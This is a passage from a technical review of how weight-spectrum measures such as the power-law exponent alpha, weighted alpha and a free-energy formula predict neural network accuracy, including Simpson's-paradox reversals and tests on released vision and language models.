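| $\alpha$ | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Weighted alpha | 0.11 | −0.53 |
| Misfit of the power law | −0.22 | −0.66 |

The value of $\tau$ for $\alpha$ was negative in all ten groups, though it was only −0.10 in one. This is some of the best evidence for $\alpha$ because depth can't explain the result, although differences in training settings still can.

Task 1 had no paradox, because the spectral norm had the wrong sign both at fixed depth and in the pooled data, and $\alpha$ had the right sign in both. The claim that norms work across architectures and $\alpha$ works within them is therefore too general.

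Martin and Mahoney argue that weighted alpha succeeds because its two factors correct each other's reversals. This fits Task 2, where the paradox disappeared for weighted alpha. But in Task 1, weighted alpha had almost no correlation with accuracy at fixed depth in most groups, and in one group the correlation was strong but in the wrong direction ($\tau = 0.70$). Martin and Mahoney suspect that many of the Task 1 networks were overtrained, because test accuracy often fell as training accuracy rose.

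The misfit in the last row is the largest difference between the spectrum's cumulative distribution and that of the fitted power law. In Task 2, it predicted accuracy about as well as $\alpha$ did, so how closely a spectrum resembles a power law may matter as much as the exponent.

### How pooling could reverse other predictors

Any predictor that ranked the six invented networks in the same order as $\alpha$ would show the same reversal. Measured gradient variance could easily do so because it is summed over all the weights. A deeper network with twice as many weights and the same variance per weight has twice the total variance. If the deeper networks are also more accurate, high variance will be associated with good test performance in the pooled data, even if the network with lower variance does better at every depth.

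In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, higher gradient variance after one epoch was associated with a smaller generalization gap when depth varied, but with a larger gap when the learning rate varied. The sign of the pooled correlation therefore depends on how many depths and learning rates the experimenters include. The granulated score reduces this problem.

The gradient noise scale carries a similar risk in language models, because it rises as the loss falls. When models at different stages of training are compared, the later ones will tend to have higher noise scales and better test performance, whatever the relation among models at the same stage.

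Whether the pooled or the grouped correlation is more relevant depends on which models are being compared. The correlation within a fixed architecture is the relevant one for choosing its learning rate. Someone choosing between downloaded models of different depths needs a measure that also works across depths, and the Task 2 results suggest that plain $\alpha$ may not.

### Alpha in translation and language models

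Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, compared 28 measures on transformers. They trained 360 models to translate German into English, varying the number of training examples, the learning rate, the width and the depth. They judged each model's quality by its BLEU score on test sentences, which measures how much its translations overlap with human ones.

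Norm-based measures predicted the generalization gap well but often ranked models incorrectly by test performance, while measures of the spectrum's shape did the reverse. In this experiment, the gap and the test score often ranked the models in opposite orders, so a measure that predicted one well would predict the other poorly.

For plain $\alpha$, the relation was clearest among well-tuned models. Yang and colleagues took the best model for each of five amounts of training data and found that those with higher BLEU scores had heavier tails. But the amount of training data could explain both the higher scores and the heavier tails. Among badly tuned models, the correlation could reverse. When the group included models trained with especially high learning rates, the pooled data showed another Simpson's paradox.

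Yang and colleagues also followed each model through training and ranked its epochs. The best measure on average was the decay rate of an exponential curve fitted to the spectrum, which assumes that the tail is not a power law. They class this rate as a measure of shape, but it also depends on scale. Doubling all the weights quadruples the eigenvalues and divides the rate by four, while $\alpha$ stays the same. The rate may have done well partly because the weights grew as translation improved. Growing weights would also explain why the norms, which should be smaller in better models, tended to be larger.

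Yang and colleagues then tested 51 released transformers, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5 models. They didn't measure performance but assumed that larger and deeper versions of the same model are better, so the test shows how well a measure detects size. Measures of shape did better than norms, but none had a particularly strong rank correlation. In a set of 24 BERT models with different widths and depths, the misfit of a truncated power law correctly predicted that wider and deeper models are better. The same curve's truncation rate gave the correct prediction for width but incorrectly predicted that shallower models are better.

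### A best value instead of the smallest

Early work on $\alpha$ treated smaller values as better. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) argue that the best value is 2, which they interpret as a boundary between generalization and overfitting. On this view, a fall in $\alpha$ from 4 to 2 is an improvement, but a fall below 2 may indicate overfitting.

They call their theory semi-empirical because, like semi-empirical methods in nuclear physics and chemistry, it combines a theoretical formula with measured inputs. The formula comes from the statistical physics of learning, and the measured input is a layer's weight spectrum. The theory uses them to estimate how much the layer contributes to the network's quality. It also gives a second condition for an ideal layer, based on a technique that physicists use to relate a system's behaviour at different scales.

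Martin and Hinrichs tested their assumptions on a network with three layers and reported excellent agreement. In large released models, they found that $\alpha$ and the second condition largely agree about which layers are close to ideal. But both come from the same spectrum, so their agreement doesn't show that either one predicts performance on new data.

### The free-energy formula

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) derived another measure, the free energy, from probability theory in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. The earlier layers of a network turn each input into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer multiplies these by a matrix $W$ to produce the outputs. Suppose we keep the features but draw $W$ at random from a Gaussian distribution. If the features are good, many choices of $W$ reproduce the correct training labels, so those labels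 are fairly probable. The free energy is the negative logarithm of their probability, so lower values are better.

This calculation normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues avoid it by assuming squared loss, a perfect fit to every training label, and a $W$ that is the smallest matrix achieving that fit. The part of the free energy that depends on the features can then be written in terms of $W$ alone. The rest depends only on the labels and cancels when one compares models trained on the same data. For a network with $m$ outputs, this leaves

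$$F=\frac{r}{2m}\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top W)-\frac{1}{2m}\ln\det(W^\top W)+\frac12\ln\frac{2\pi}{r},$$

where $r$ sets how strongly the theory expects small weights. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of their logarithms. In words, the free energy is half of $r$ times the average eigenvalue, minus half the average logarithm of the eigenvalues, plus a term that depends only on $r$. The first part penalizes large weights, and the second penalizes eigenvalues near zero.

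The value of $r$ that minimizes $F$ is 1 divided by the average eigenvalue. With this choice, the formula becomes

$$F=\text{constant}+\frac12\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}.$$

The two means are equal only if all the eigenvalues are equal. For example, eigenvalues of 2 and 2 add nothing to the constant, 1 and 3 add 0.07, and 0.1 and 3.9 add 0.58. At the best $r$, an even spectrum therefore gives a lower free energy, and a heavy tail, in which a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest, tends to raise it.

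### What "optimal heaviness" means

To connect the free energy to heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues assume that trained spectra follow the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution of Hodgkinson and colleagues. It has the parameter $\kappa$, which controls how strongly the eigenvalues repel each other, and a second parameter $\beta$, which sets how early the tail is cut off. They define heaviness as $h=\kappa/\beta$. If the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the part of the free energy that depends on $h$ is

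$$\frac{r h}{4\gamma}-\frac12\ln h,$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of columns of the weight matrix divided by the number of rows. This has a single minimum at $h=2\gamma/r$. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $r=0.25$, the best heaviness is 4. Halving it raises the free energy by 0.10, and doubling it raises the free energy by 0.15.

In this model, however, the average eigenvalue is $h/(2\gamma)$. For a given layer, heaviness is thus proportional to the average eigenvalue, and its optimum is a best overall size of the weights rather than a best tail exponent. The shape depends on $\kappa$. From the formulas that Wilson and colleagues give for the mean and the mean square, the variance of the eigenvalues divided by their squared mean is

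$$\gamma+\frac{2\gamma}{\kappa}.$$

At $\gamma=0.5$, this ratio is 1.5 for $\kappa=1$ and 0.6 for $\kappa=10$, so a larger $\kappa$ at the same average means a more even spectrum. Wilson and colleagues prove that once heaviness is at its optimum, the free energy falls as $\kappa$ grows. In the limit of large $\kappa$, the spectrum has the Marchenko-Pastur shape of a random matrix. They argue that trained networks can't reach this limit, because random weights would not fit a complex training set.

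Among spectra with the best average eigenvalue, the theory ranks the one closest to a random matrix highest, so it doesn't imply that a heavier tail is better, despite the paper's title. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the earlier view that a heavier tail reflects more of the useful correlations in the data.

### Tests on released models

Wilson and colleagues compared the free energy with the older measures on ImageNet classifiers from torchvision, a public model library. The table gives each measure's Spearman rank correlation with accuracy. Like Kendall's $\tau$, this correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it is expected to be negative in every column.

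| Models | Free energy | Weighted alpha | Plain $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, VGG and DenseNet with the weights used in the earlier study | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| Convolutional networks without dropout before the last layer, weights of May 2026 | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Networks with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Weighted alpha predicted accuracy very well on the old weights, but its correlation had the wrong sign on the current ones. New architectures don't fully explain the change, because the correlation for the ResNets alone weakened from −1.00 to −0.20 when newer weights replaced the old ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since tuned these models so heavily that the weights are over-regularized in some sense. Whatever the reason, the relation between weighted alpha and accuracy depends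 on how developers trained the models, which people who download them often don't know.

The free energy's correlation of −0.71 holds only after excluding vision transformers and networks with dropout before the last layer. The excluded models showed no overall correlation, and among the VGG models, which use such dropout, the correlation had the wrong sign, at +0.81. Wilson and colleagues propose that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the last layer, and that splitting a network into features and a last layer may be too crude for vision transformers. They offered these explanations after seeing the results, so the explanations still need to be tested on new models.

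For language models, they tested six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights and six Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 397 billion. The free energy correlated at −0.66 with Pythia's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and at −0.77 with Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. With only six models in each family, a random ranking would produce a correlation at least as strong in the expected direction about 9% of the time for Pythia and about 5% of the time for Qwen3.5.

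Larger models in a series also usually score higher, so the number of weights alone might predict these results as well as the free energy does, or better. Language models have more possible output tokens than features, so some eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are zero and the logarithm of its determinant is infinite. Wilson and colleagues therefore use $WW^\top$ for these models, but they acknowledge that this version doesn't directly allow comparisons between models with different numbers of features, which models of different sizes usually have. The derivation also assumes a perfect fit to the training data, which large language models don't reach.

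### Following one model through training

The correlations were higher within single training runs. For ResNet-50, Wilson and colleagues found that free energy and test loss had a correlation of 0.927 on CIFAR-100 and 0.984 on CIFAR-10. For Pythia models with 1 billion and 12 billion weights, the correlations were 0.986 and 0.965. These correlations are positive because both quantities should be low in a good model.

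The paper sets $r$ to 1 divided by the average eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error and keeps it constant for the whole run. At that epoch, the average eigenvalue is then exactly $1/r$, which is also the condition for optimal heaviness. This choice of $r$ therefore guarantees the reported result that the ResNets had their lowest test error when heaviness reached its optimum. The results do show that the average eigenvalue kept changing in one direction as the networks went from underfitting to overfitting, but not that the theory could have predicted when to stop training.

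When $r$ instead came from the average eigenvalue at each epoch, the correlation was very poor for the image classifiers. For the language models, it was good with either choice. The language models' heaviness stayed near its optimum while $\kappa$ grew and test loss fell, as the theory predicts. But many quantities change steadily during pretraining, so a high correlation over time is weak evidence for any one of them. The result also depended on the layer. In the 12-billion-weight Pythia model, the correlation was strong but in the wrong direction for most of the matrices that compute attention queries and keys.

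### Predictors that don't use the tail

Martin or Mahoney co-wrote all of these tests of $\alpha$ and the free energy. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, a separate group at Google (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) trained about 120,000 very small convolutional networks on four image data sets, then trained a second model to predict each network's test accuracy from its weights.

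The most successful input was a list of 56 statistics. For each of the four layers, it contained the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and quartiles of the weights, and the same seven statistics for the biases (constants that a layer adds to its outputs). On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, an ensemble of decision trees using this list reached an $R^2$ of 0.984 on networks outside its training set. Using only seven statistics for the whole network still gave 0.914. Shuffling the weights within each layer would not change any of these statistics, but it would destroy a heavy-tailed spectrum.

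The predictors could also rank networks trained on other data sets and, fairly well, much larger ResNets. Unlike $\alpha$, they must first be trained on thousands of networks whose accuracy is known. The small networks, with 4,970 weights each, reached at most 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and many did no better than guessing. Unterthiner and colleagues saw no overfitting in them, so training and test accuracy were nearly the same. The predictors had mainly learned to tell successful training from failed training, which is easier than finding the model that generalizes best among several that all fit their training data.
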